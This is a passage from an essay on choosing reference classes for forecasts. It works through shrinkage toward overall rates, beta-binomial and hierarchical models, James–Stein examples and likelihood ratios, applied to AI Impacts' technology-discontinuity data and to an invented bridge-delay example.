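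The example depends on the 80% being true. If the true chance after a change were 50%, the ministry would spend £3 million to avoid an expected loss of £2.5 million, and would have done better to ignore the contractor. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because expected value in the theorem is calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities. The theorem requires her to move to her conditional probability when she learns of the change, but that probability need not be 80%. An analyst who goes from 40% to 55% because she distrusts a sample of five has used the information as fully as one who goes to 80%.

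The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931, and Torsell's account of it shows where the true frequencies matter. In her example, a card drawn from a full pack has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). If the card has a mark on its back, the chance becomes 1 in 5, because a fifth of the marked cards are known to be court cards. Hosiasson first argued that a person who uses such facts will actually gain at least as much over a series of bets as someone who ignores them, but this assumes that the person's probabilities match the real frequencies. Someone who had seen only five marked cards, one of them a king, could not assume that. In her second argument, Hosiasson drops that assumption and concludes only that the expected gain is larger by the person's own probabilities.

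Good's theorem covers people who learn a fact for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence. The extension matters to a forecaster who is only two-thirds sure that her case is a performance proxy. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. One of these is that learning the fact does not itself change the outcome. That could be false if the ministry's questions about a contractor's finances frightened off its bank, but it is a safe enough assumption for someone reading about a bankruptcy in the newspaper.

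Thorn (2017), in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, defends narrow classes on the grounds of forecast accuracy rather than the value of decisions. He compares policies that give the same probability to all cases the forecaster cannot tell apart. He scores them with proper scoring rules, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, under which a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. He proves that, under any proper rule, no policy of this kind has a better total score than giving each case the outcome's frequency in its most specific class.

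Forecasting 80% for each of the five bridges with a new contractor gives a total squared error of 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8, while forecasting 40% gives 4 × 0.6² + 0.4² = 1.6. No single forecast for all five can do better than 80%, because 80% is the average of their outcomes, and the average of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them.

But the analyst already knows how those five bridges turned out and is forecasting a sixth. The relevant frequency is the one among all bridges with a new contractor, including those not yet built. Thorn's result applies if she knows that frequency exactly. He acknowledges this limit, since the narrowest class contains only the case being forecast. For the performance proxies, a forecast of 0% earns an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, if the jump happens.

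### Narrow classes with imprecise rates

Reichenbach's rule avoids this problem by requiring reliable statistics, which Thorn (2019) describes in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* as a "relatively precise-valued" frequency. The forecaster still has a precise rate for a broad class and a vague one for a narrow class. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, Levi (1996) criticised a review of base-rate research for giving too little attention to how precision interacts with information about the reference class, and for neglecting the possibility that a probability judgement may be indeterminate. An indeterminate judgement would let the forecaster report a range instead of a single number. But a range of 28 to 99% would not help the ministry decide whether to hire the ferry, because it includes probabilities on both sides of the ministry's 60% threshold.

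The philosophers Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed a rule for choosing between such ranges. If the range for the narrow class contains the range for the broad class, the forecaster uses the broad one because it is more precise. If neither range contains the other, she uses the narrow class. If she treats the overall rate of 39% as exact, she would keep it after seeing no jumps in six or seven performance proxies, since the interval for seven ends at 41%. The interval for eight ends at 37%, so she would drop the overall rate entirely, though one more proxy without a jump should not make that much difference.

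Kyburg and Teng's rule also ignores where in the range the broad rate falls. Suppose a company fills urns with red and black balls, 51% of them red. All we know about its Taiwan division is that between 1% and 52% of its balls are red. We should guess that a ball from a Taiwanese urn is black, since nearly the whole range is below one half. The rule gives 51%, so we would guess red. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she sees that the range from her six cases, 0 to 46%, includes the broad rate of 39% and concludes that those cases are no reason to lower her forecast.

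Thorn's own solution is to estimate the narrow class's frequency from the broad class's. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and Bill belongs to its command unit of ten. We know only that either 20% or 30% of the unit are non-commissioned officers. Thorn considers every possible group of ten soldiers with one of those two percentages. Slightly more of these groups have 20%, so he gives that value slightly more weight, and the chance that Bill is a non-commissioned officer is just under 25%. If we knew nothing about the command unit, the same reasoning would give exactly 25%. This supports starting from the overall rate when a cell is empty.

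A later critic showed that the method gives strange results when the possible values are further apart. If either 20% or 40% of the unit are officers of this kind, Bill's chance is 27%. If the alternatives are 20% and 60%, his chance falls to 22%, even though the higher value has gone up. This happens because a randomly chosen group of ten would hardly ever contain six of the 25 officers, so the method almost rules out 60%.

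But command units are not random groups of soldiers, and people don't choose indicators at random either. They break down smoking rates by age, sex and education because they expect these to matter, and the rates do differ a great deal between such groups. The critic therefore proposes measuring how far the subgroups that people actually use tend to differ from their parent classes. The forecaster would start with that spread as her expectation for the cell, then update it with the cell's own cases. Her estimate would stay close to the overall rate if the cell is small and move most of the way to the cell's own rate if it is large. This seems to me right in principle, but, as the critic concedes, nobody has measured the spread in general.

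The starting expectation matters most when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues show that several standard ways of representing complete ignorance, which usually give similar answers, then give very different ones. After no events in six cases, treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 7%, and neither estimate uses the other 32 trends.

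### Choosing before looking at the outcomes

A forecaster should decide whether to split the cases before she sees how the matching ones ended. She first counts the cases in the cell and calculates the break-even gap, √(q(1 − q) × (1/n − 1/N)), using the overall rate for q. Then she writes down how far she expects the indicator to move the true rate, and why.

A forecaster can ignore the second indicator if she has no good reason to expect an effect, or if she expects one well below the break-even gap. With six matching cases and a true gap of 9 points, the overall rate is typically off by 12 points and the rate among the matching cases by 20. The choice also doesn't matter if every plausible estimate would lead to the same decision.

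She should split the cases if the expected gap is well above the break-even gap and the cell is large enough to estimate the new rate. For a cell of 20 independent cases, the break-even gap is 8 points, so an expected gap of 25 would justify using the cell. Among the metric types, product features come closest to this. With 16 trends, their break-even gap is 9 points and their observed gap is 29. But the 16 trends cover only eight subjects, which raises the break-even gap to about 15 points, and people may have nominated many of the trends because they had jumped.

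Most indicators a forecaster cares about fall between these two situations, because they probably matter but few past cases share them. For the performance proxies, the right figure is almost certainly above 0% and probably below 39%.

She can combine the two rates instead of choosing one. Suppose the true gap is exactly at the threshold for six cases, so the cell's rate and the overall rate are each typically off by 20 points. If their errors were independent, a simple average of the two would typically be off by 14 points, because the errors would partly cancel. The overlap between the cell and the class raises this to 15, which is still better than either estimate alone. The two rates don't have to be weighted equally, and shrinkage is a way of choosing the weights according to the size of the cell.

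## Pulling a small cell's rate towards the overall rate

Shrinkage adds imaginary past cases to a cell before the forecaster calculates its rate. The event happens among the imaginary cases exactly as often as in the full reference class. Suppose k of the n real cases in the cell had the event, the overall rate is p, and she adds m imaginary cases. Then m·p of those had the event, and her estimate is

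(k + m·p) / (n + m).

The number m is the prior strength. For the performance proxies, k is 0, n is 6 and p is 15/38, or 39.5%. With m = 4, she adds four imaginary trends with 1.58 jumps among them, so the estimate is 1.58/10, or about 16%.

The same formula is a weighted average of the two rates, with a weight of n/(n + m) on the cell's own rate and m/(n + m) on the overall rate. With m = 4, the cell's own rate gets 60% of the weight if the cell has six cases and 94% if it has sixty. The table below applies several prior strengths to two types of metric and to the five bridges with a new contractor.

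| Prior strength m | Performance proxies (0 of 6) | Product features (11 of 16) | Bridges with a new contractor (4 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 0% | 69% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 65% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 63% | 62% |
| 10 | 25% | 57% | 53% |
| Unlimited (overall rate) | 39% | 39% | 40% |

Ten imaginary cases raise the rate for performance proxies by 25 points but lower the rate for product features, the larger cell, by 11. In the bridge example, whether the ministry should hire the ferry also depends on m, since the estimate is above the ministry's 60% threshold for any m below 5.

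### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the true rate for performance proxies could only be 20%, 40% or 60%, and the forecaster thinks these equally likely before she counts. If the rate is 20%, the chance of no jumps in six trends is 0.8^6, or 26%. If it is 40%, the chance is 4.7%, and if it is 60%, 0.4%. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to one. The three rates then have probabilities of 84%, 15% and 1%, and their average is 23.5%, down from 40% before she counted.

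The beta-binomial model does the same with every rate between 0 and 1:

1. If the true rate is r, the chance of k events in n independent cases is proportional to r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k). This is the binomial part.
2. Before counting, the forecaster gives each possible r a weight proportional to r^(a − 1) × (1 − r)^(b − 1). This is the beta distribution. Its average is a/(a + b), and the weight gathers more closely around that average when a and b are large.
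3. She multiplies the two expressions and gets r^(a + k − 1) × (1 − r)^(b + n − k − 1). This is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b.
4. The new average is therefore (a + k)/(a + b + n).
5. She wants the starting average to be the overall rate, so she sets a = m·p and b = m·(1 − p). The new average becomes (k + m·p)/(n + m).

This average is also her probability for the next case in the cell. Statisticians like the beta distribution mostly because it makes step 3 easy, but its exact shape hardly matters here. A beta distribution with m = 8 has the same average and spread as the three equally likely rates, and with it the formula gives 23%.

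Two older rules are special cases. Laplace's rule of succession treats all rates as equally likely, which means a = b = 1, so the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior sets a = b = ½, which gives (k + ½)/(n + 1). The two rules give the earlier 12.5% and 7%, respectively, for the performance proxies, and 67% and 68% for the product features.

Both rules shrink towards 50%, Laplace's with a prior strength of 2 and Jeffreys' with a prior strength of 1. This is defensible for a forecaster who has only the six trends. A forecaster with 38 trends can shrink towards their overall rate, which is a better centre, although the difference here is small (10% instead of 12.5% at m = 2). The difference is much larger for rare events. The older X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. If a new agent had caused none in its first six patients, Laplace's rule would give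 a 12.5% risk for the next patient, while adding two imaginary patients at the old rate would give 0.04%.

### How strong the pull should be

The prior strength depends on how much the true rates differ from cell to cell. If they follow a beta distribution, their standard deviation s, roughly the typical distance between a cell's true rate and the overall rate, is √(p(1 − p)/(m + 1)). Turned round, this gives

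m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1.

A forecaster should use m = 23 if she expects metric types to differ from the overall rate by about 10 points, m = 5 if she expects about 20, and m = 1.7 if she expects about 30. At about 18 points, the break-even gap for a cell of six, m is about 6, so the cell's rate and the overall rate get equal weight. For the bridges, an m of 5 also corresponds to 20 points, so the analyst should advise hiring the ferry if she thinks facts like a change of contractor typically move the true rate by more than 20 points.

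She can also estimate m from the cells. Their observed rates differ partly by chance, which is easy to calculate, and partly because the true rates differ. For each cell in AI Impacts' table, she squares the gap between its rate and the overall rate, multiplies by the number of trends, and divides by p(1 − p), which is 0.239.

| Cell | Trends | Observed rate | Gap from 39.5% | n × gap² / 0.239 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
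| Product feature | 16 | 68.8% | +29.3 points | 5.74 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 37.5% | −2.0 points | 0.01 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0% | −39.5 points | 3.91 |
| Other types | 8 | 12.5% | −27.0 points | 2.44 |
| Sum | 38 | | | 12.10 |

If all four cells had the same true rate, this sum would average about 3, the number of cells minus one. At the other extreme, every cell's true rate would be either 0 or 100%. The sum would then average N − Σn²/N, where N is the total number of trends and Σn² adds up the squared cell sizes. That is 38 − 420/38, or 26.9. The observed sum lies 38% of the way from the lower figure to the upper:

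(12.1 − 3) / (26.9 − 3) = 0.38.

In the beta-binomial model this share equals 1/(m + 1), so m = 1/0.38 − 1 = 1.6. Statisticians call this a moment estimate, because it matches an observed average to the one the model predicts. With m = 1.6, the estimated rate for the performance proxies is 1.6 × 0.395 / (6 + 1.6), or about 8%, and for the product features it is 66%.

The calculation treats the 38 trends as separate evidence, but they come from only about 21 areas. A simple correction is to count each trend as 21/38 of a case. The observed rates stay the same, but the sum falls to 6.7 and its upper figure to 14.9. The share becomes (6.7 − 3)/(14.9 − 3) = 0.31, which gives m = 2.2. The six performance proxies count as 3.3 cases, so the estimate is 2.2 × 0.395 / (3.3 + 2.2), or about 16%. Most of the increase from 8% comes from the smaller cell rather than the larger m. The correction assumes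 that overlap is equally common in all four cells, but overlap is probably heaviest among the product features.

### Baseball averages and James–Stein

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule of this kind for groups whose measurements have normally distributed errors of equal variance. They proved that with three or more groups, the rule has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1977) explain that people find this paradoxical because a player's own average seems the obvious forecast of his future average.

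Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average (the share of attempts that end in a hit) for the rest of the season, usually several hundred more attempts.

They put the averages on a scale where chance alone gives each one a variance of about 1. The squared distances from the group's mean added up to 19.0. If all the players had been equally good, the sum would have averaged 17, so nearly all of the variation looked like luck. The rule moves every player towards the mean by the fraction (18 − 3)/19.0, or 79%. That corresponds to a prior strength of about 170 attempts, far more than the 45 each player had made.

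| Player | First 45 attempts | After shrinkage | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Most of the gain came from using the group's mean. Predicting that mean for every player would have given a total of about 5.7 on the same figures, so including the players' own records reduced the error only slightly further.

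Their computer simulation better shows how much a compromise can reduce error. For each of 17 sample sizes, they used 500 simulated experiments to estimate the false-alarm rate of a common statistical test, which is supposed to be 5%. Using the estimates unchanged gave a total error of 18.9, assuming 5% for every sample size gave 23.4, and shrinking the estimates towards 5% gave 10.2.

Efron and Morris chose these examples because they expected the method to do well, though they write that they held back no negative results. The theorem also assumes normal errors, which counts from six cases do not have. The baseball data are closer to a forecaster's cells because each attempt either succeeds or fails, but 45 attempts are many more than six.

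### Official statistics for small places

Government statisticians face the same problem when they need a poverty or income figure for a place where a national survey reached only a few households. In *Small Area Estimation*, Ghosh and Rao (1994) describe the usual remedy as borrowing strength from related areas. They compared several methods on artificial data resembling a population of businesses and found that methods that estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data had a distinct advantage for most purposes.

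Shrinkage is especially useful when sample sizes differ. Efron and Morris also studied toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. In one city the observed rate was 29% above what its age structure implied, but with a standard error of 30 points. In another it was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first figure to 3.5% and the second only to 19%, which reversed the order of the two cities. Nobody knew the true rates, so the example can't show whether shrinkage made the estimates more accurate.

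Fay and Herriot (1979) adapted the James–Stein rule to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, using samples from the 1970 census. They pulled each place's sample figure towards a regression prediction based on other known facts about the place, instead of towards one national average. Their estimates had a smaller average error than the sample figures or the averages for the surrounding counties. The Census Bureau adopted these estimates for a programme that shared federal revenue with local governments.

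The Bureau has also used models of this kind to estimate poverty in states and counties, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of ACS Data to Produce SAIPE Model-Based Estimates of Poverty* explains. The U.S. Census Bureau weights the regression prediction by

sampling variance / (sampling variance + lack of fit),

where the sampling variance is the survey's chance error and the lack of fit is the variance of the true figures around the prediction. In the beta-binomial model, the same ratio works out as m/(n + m), the weight that a forecaster gives to the overall rate.

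These statisticians have also had to deal with zero counts like the 0-of-6 cell. Slud (2003), in *Assessing Fit of SAIPE Models to Census and CPS County Child-Poverty Rates*, notes that the county method then in use discarded every sampled county where the survey had found no poor children, because the method used the logarithm of their number and zero has no logarithm. A forecaster who dropped the six performance-proxy trends because none of them jumped would raise her overall rate from 39% to 47% (15 of 32). The beta-binomial formula can handle zeros, so she can keep those trends.

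### Too few cells to estimate the spread

Efron and Morris had 18 players and 36 cities, while AI Impacts' table has four cells. If one of the six performance proxies had jumped, the moment estimate of m would have been 2.9 instead of 1.6, and the estimate for that cell would have been 25% instead of 8%. After the correction for overlap, it is unclear whether the true rates differ. If they were all equal, the right m would be infinite, and a sum of 6.7 or more would still occur about 8% of the time.

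A full hierarchical model deals with this by treating the spread as another unknown. The forecaster starts with a probability distribution over possible spreads and updates it with the counts in all the cells. She then averages her estimate over the updated distribution instead of treating a single value of m as correct.

The starting distribution matters when there are few cells. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, illustrates this with experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test, in eight schools. Treating all spreads as equally likely worked well for the eight schools, where the data supported spreads of up to about 20 points. With only the first three schools, the same assumption left a long tail of implausibly large spreads, which would have caused too little shrinkage. With one or two schools, there would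 have been no shrinkage.

For fewer than about five groups, Gelman suggests a half-Cauchy distribution. It is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so large spreads start out less likely but strong data can still support them. He set its scale to 25 points for the three schools, slightly above the spread he expected. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) gives further arguments for this choice. Gelman advises against the inverse-gamma family, which many people used because it looked neutral. In the eight-school example it had a sharp peak near zero, which largely determined the answer.

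A simplified version for the four metric types takes a few lines of code. It holds the overall rate at 39.5% and treats five possible spreads of the true rates as equally likely beforehand. For each spread, the beta-binomial model gives the probability of the four counts in the table. These counts are about eleven times as likely with a spread of 20 points as with no spread.

| Spread of the true rates | Prior strength m | Probability after seeing the counts | Estimate for 0 of 6 |
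|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | unlimited | 4% | 39% |
| 10 points | 23 | 13% | 31% |
| 20 points | 5.0 | 38% | 18% |
| 30 points | 1.7 | 37% | 9% |
| 40 points | 0.5 | 9% | 3% |

Averaging the last column with these probabilities gives 16%. The moment estimate, which used the same 38 trends and also ignored the overlap between them, was 8%. The average is higher because a smaller spread could raise that 8% by up to 31 points, while a larger one could lower it by at most 8. If the forecaster weights the five spreads by a half-Cauchy distribution with a scale of 20 points, the average rises to 20%. Allowing for overlap would probably raise it a little more.

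Gelman worked with test scores, whose spread has no fixed upper limit. The spread of a set of rates around 39.5% cannot exceed 49 points, so the absurdly large values from the three schools cannot occur here. The choice between reasonable starting distributions still changes the answer by several points, and four cells are too few to show which one is right.

*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favours a half-normal distribution for the spread, which falls off faster than the half-Cauchy. For a single best estimate of the spread, it recommends a distribution that keeps the estimate away from zero. The moment estimate, by contrast, is zero whenever the sum for four cells is below 3. This implies that the true rates do not differ at all, so the forecaster would ignore the indicator because of a chance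 result.

The hierarchical estimates also improve the earlier forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster who thought the index was twice as likely to be a performance proxy as a product feature got 23% from the unadjusted rates. The hierarchical model gives 16% for a performance proxy and 62% for a product feature, so her forecast becomes 2/3 × 16% + 1/3 × 62%, or about 31%. Both forecasts give the chance of a large jump at some point in a trend's history, not in a given year.

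### Cells that are not interchangeable

Shrinking every cell towards the same rate assumes that the cells are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the forecaster could swap their labels without changing her beliefs. The true rates may still differ, but she has no reason beforehand to expect a higher rate in one cell than in another.

Metric types do not quite meet this condition. Suppose a forecaster was convinced, before counting, that designers have less room for trade-offs near a product's overall purpose. She should then have expected fewer jumps among performance proxies, so 39% is too high a centre for that cell. If she had expected 25%, four imaginary cases at that rate would give an estimate of 1/10, or 10%, instead of 16%. Fay and Herriot's regression similarly predicts a different centre for each small place.

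The reason for lowering the centre has to be independent of the six trends. A forecaster who sees 0 of 6, concludes that performance proxies must be special, and lowers the centre to match has counted the same evidence twice. A forecaster who learned of the argument from Grace's study, alongside the counts, should take care to avoid this.

Some cells may also vary more than others. Efron and Morris knew that the test in their simulation comes closer to its nominal 5% as samples grow, so they split the 17 sample sizes into two groups and shrank the estimates for the larger sizes more. The total error fell only from 10.2 to 9.9, or to 8.9 with a bolder version of the rule. Four cells are far too few to estimate two separate spreads.

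The row for "other types" has a different problem. It mixes whole industries, social outcomes and measures of value, which are unlikely to share one true rate. Leaving it out lowers the moment estimate of m only from 1.6 to 1.4. The overall rate rises to 47%, and the estimate for performance proxies is 9%, so this row is not responsible for the low figure.

### A cell that really is exceptional

The James–Stein rule lowers the expected total error, but it may make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. Shrinkage cut the average of Clemente, an exceptional hitter, to .290, but he went on to hit .346. With 18 players, the expected squared error for a single player can be more than four times as large as it would be without shrinkage.

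This could matter a great deal for the performance proxies, because a lower total error across four types of metric doesn't help someone who wants to forecast one AI index. If the true rate for performance proxies is 5%, the cell's own rate is typically off by 9 points and the estimate with m = 4 by 15. If the true rate is 20%, the errors are 16 and 13 points, and at 40% they are 20 and 12. Shrinkage with m = 4 is typically more accurate than the cell's own rate for any true rate between about 13% and 75%. A forecaster should therefore prefer the raw 0% only if she already has good reason to think that large jumps in such metrics are very rare.

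Efron and Morris tested a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. One version cut the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of using his own average, and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. It put Clemente at .351, very close to his result. But it put Munson, who went on to hit .316, at .218, compared with .244 under full shrinkage. The error for Munson was the largest under every version, and limiting the shrinkage made it larger.

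Knowledge from outside the table is a better guide. Clemente's earlier seasons had already shown that he was exceptional, so anyone who followed baseball could have given him a higher centre. A forecaster with a specific theory about performance proxies can include it as a separate possibility. Suppose that before counting, she thought there was a 20% chance that such metrics never make large jumps, and otherwise used the formula with m = 4. No jumps in six trends is certain under the theory and has a 16% chance otherwise. Her probability for the theory rises to

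0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 61%,

and her estimate falls from 16% to about 6%. The theory has a large effect because six trends without a jump fit it perfectly. She should be able to explain why she gave it 20% before she saw them.

### Cells with no cases

When a cell is empty, k and n are both zero, so the formula returns p, whatever the prior strength. The forecaster then uses the overall rate, but she should be much less confident in it than the 38 trends might suggest, because they are evidence about trends in general and the new type may differ. With m = 4, a single case in the cell would move her estimate from 39% to 52% if it had a large jump, or to 32% if it did not. Two cases without a jump, which is all the AI trends provide, would lower it to 26%.

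She also has to decide which average to start from. The overall rate of 39% counts each trend once, and 16 of the 38 trends are product features. Averaging the four types' rates, with each type counted once, gives 30%. If the types differ substantially and the new case belongs to a type nobody has studied, 30% is the better starting point, because the new type is one more draw from the collection of types. If the types hardly differ, she should use 39%, which makes better use of the data.

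Cells that combine two indicators are often empty. None of the 40 bridges both stood over tidal water and had a new contractor, so the formula returns the overall rate, 40%, for that combination. But this ignores the 5 bridges with a new contractor and the 10 over tidal water. With m = 4, shrinkage gives 62% for bridges with a new contractor and 26% for those over tidal water. The analyst has good reason to use both rates, but the beta-binomial formula shrinks one cell at a time and cannot combine them. She could combine the evidence with a regression that shrinks each indicator's effect or, more simply, by multiplying likelihood ratios.

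## Updating the overall rate with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how many times as often an indicator appears in cases where the event happened as in cases where it did not. Of the 16 bridges that opened more than a year late, 4 had a new contractor (25%). Of the other 24, 1 did (4.2%). The likelihood ratio for a new contractor is 25/4.2, or 6.

To use this ratio, the analyst works with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 40% chance of a late opening means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a change of contractor as

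P(late | new contractor) = P(new contractor | late) × P(late) / P(new contractor).

The same rule gives the chance that the bridge is not late. If she divides one equation by the other, P(new contractor) cancels, which leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

For the bridge, the updated odds are 0.67 × 6 = 4. She divides the odds by one plus the odds to get the probability, which is 4/5, or 80%.

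This is the rate she already had from the five bridges, and it is no more reliable than before. The odds form is useful when the overall rate and the likelihood ratio come from different data. Suppose a national register shows that 20% of bridges open more than a year late, but does not record changes of contractor. She can take the starting odds from the register (0.2/0.8 = 0.25) and the ratio from her 40 detailed histories. The new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%, which she could not have calculated from either source alone.

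### A ratio from one table and a rate from another

A forecaster of technological jumps is in a similar position. The trends that AI Impacts studied are coded by metric type, but the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. Sempere's 50 technologies came from a ready-made list, so they give a fairer overall rate, but he did not code metric types.

"Product feature" describes 11 of the 15 trends with a large discontinuity (73%) and 5 of the 23 without one (22%). The likelihood ratio is 73.3/21.7, or about 3.4. Its logarithm has a standard error of roughly

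√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀),

where a of the n₁ cases with the event have the indicator, and b of the n₀ cases without it. For product features this is √(1/11 − 1/15 + 1/5 − 1/23) = 0.43. Going 1.96 standard errors either way from the logarithm of 3.4 and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 7.8.

| Starting rate | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3.4 | Ratio 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Sempere, large and robust jumps) | 11% | 23% | 40% |
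| 24% (Sempere, big jumps) | 32% | 52% | 71% |

If the metric is not a product feature, the ratio is (4/15)/(18/23), or 0.34, and the two starting rates fall to 3% and 10%.

The interval is too narrow because the trends overlap. The earlier correction, which counts each trend as 21/38 of a case, widens it to between 1.1 and 10. The contractor ratio is much less certain, with an interval from 0.7 to 49, because it depends on a single punctual bridge with a new contractor. Taking the overall rate from a better source does not make a ratio based on five bridges more precise.

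The two sources also define the event differently. The ratio of 3.4 is for jumps of at least 100 years, whether or not they were robust. Sempere's 24% counts jumps he judged big by eye, and his 8% is a guess at how many of them would prove large and robust. He also counted technologies rather than trends, and a technology like aviation has many metrics, only some of which are features. To combine the two sources, the forecaster must assume that features are as over-represented among Sempere's big jumps as among the hundred-year jumps.

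She can check part of this assumption by changing the threshold. With a threshold of 10 years instead of 100, AI Impacts found discontinuities in 13 of the 16 product features and 7 of the other 22 trends, which gives a ratio of (13/20)/(3/18), or 3.9. So the ratio doesn't seem to depend much on how large a jump has to be, although most of the trends that jumped are the same in both counts. The overall rate depends far more on the definition, as Sempere's own two figures show. I would use 52% for "a jump that a well-read person would call big" and 23% for "a jump that would survive a careful investigation", without averaging them.

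### Samples chosen by outcome

Medical researchers routinely trust ratios from samples whose overall rate is known to be wrong. In case-control studies, they recruit people who have a disease and people who don't, then compare their histories.

In an invented example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. Doctors recruit 100 patients, of whom 60 smoked, and 100 healthy people, of whom 30 smoked. Two-thirds of the smokers in the study have the disease (60 of 90), but only because the doctors recruited as many patients as healthy people. With 1,000 healthy people, about 300 would have smoked, and only 60 of about 360 smokers would have had the disease. The likelihood ratio, which is the percentage of patients who smoked divided by the percentage of healthy people who smoked, would still be 60%/30%, or 2, because neither percentage depends on how many people are in the other group. Multiplying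 the true starting odds of 1 to 999 by 2 gives a smoker odds of 2 to 999, or a risk of about 0.2%.

In the same way, the 39% in the AI Impacts table can be far too high while the ratio of 3.4 is about right. The table can over-represent trends that jumped, as long as features were as likely to be included as other types, both among trends that jumped and among trends that did not.

This condition is doubtful here, since people may have nominated many of the features because they had jumped. Suppose features that jumped were twice as likely to enter the table as other trends that jumped. A fair sample would then have 5.5 features for every 4 others, instead of 11, and the ratio would fall from 3.4 to 2.7. If, among the trends that did not jump, features were also half as likely to enter as other types, the ratio would be 1.6, and Sempere's 24% would rise only to 34%. Nobody knows how large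 the bias is, but it doesn't have to be large to remove most of the effect.

Case-control studies usually report an odds ratio, which forecasters can easily confuse with a likelihood ratio. The odds ratio compares cases that have the indicator with cases that lack it. For product features it is (11/5)/(4/18), or 9.9. The starting odds describe all cases, so multiplying them by 9.9 exaggerates the effect, raising Sempere's 8% to 46% instead of the 23% that the likelihood ratio gives.

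### When the count is zero

None of the 15 trends with a large discontinuity was a performance proxy, while 6 of the other 23 were. The likelihood ratio is 0/15 divided by 6/23, which is zero. Updating any starting rate with it gives zero, which is more certainty than six performance proxies can justify.

A common repair is to add half a case to each of the four counts in the table (events and non-events, each with and without the indicator). The groups of 15 and 23 then become 16 and 24, and the ratio is

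(0.5/16) / (6.5/24) = 0.12.

This lowers Sempere's 24% to about 3.5% and his 8% to 1%. But the 95% interval for the ratio now runs from 0.007 to 1.9, so the data are compatible with performance proxies jumping rather more often than other trends.

Adding half cases makes the calculation possible, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of a half, which has little to do with metric types. A forecaster who has already shrunk the cell's rate can calculate the likelihood ratio from that rate instead. The hierarchical model gave 16% for performance proxies, or odds of 0.19. Dividing by the overall odds in the same table, 15/23 or 0.65, gives a ratio of 0.29. With this ratio, Sempere's 24% falls to 8% and his 8% to 2.5%. These estimates seem better to me because the 16% takes account of how much the other metric types differ.

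### Warning signals for currency crises

Economists at the International Monetary Fund and elsewhere have used likelihood ratios, under another name, to forecast currency crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998) proposed a system that follows monthly indicators such as exports and share prices. The system treats an indicator passing a threshold as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months. They counted a month as a crisis if an index combining the currency's fall and the central bank's loss of foreign reserves was more than three standard deviations above its average for that country.

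Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, explain how the thresholds work. Each is a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, a country sends a signal whenever its credit growth is in the top fifth of its own record. The percentile is the same for every country, but the growth rate it corresponds to is not. A low threshold would cause many false signals, and a high one would miss many crises. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is

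share of calm months with a signal / share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

The noise-to-signal ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The best indicator was an overvalued real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.19, so its signals were 1/0.19, or 5.3, times as common before crises as in calm months.

Berg and Pattillo first tried to reproduce these figures with the same 20 countries and the same years. In the table, I have turned the ratios into likelihood ratios.

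| Indicator | Original likelihood ratio | Berg and Pattillo's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalued real exchange rate | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Falling exports | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Falling share prices | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Falling industrial output | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Reinhart and colleagues list output and share prices among the indicators with the best record, but in Berg and Pattillo's rerun both signalled more often in calm months than before crises. Of the 15 indicators, 12 were informative in the original study and 8 in the rerun. Berg and Pattillo could not match 14 of the 76 original crisis dates, and found that small revisions to the raw data could change the results greatly. These ratios came from about 70 crises, many more than the 15 jumps in the technology table.

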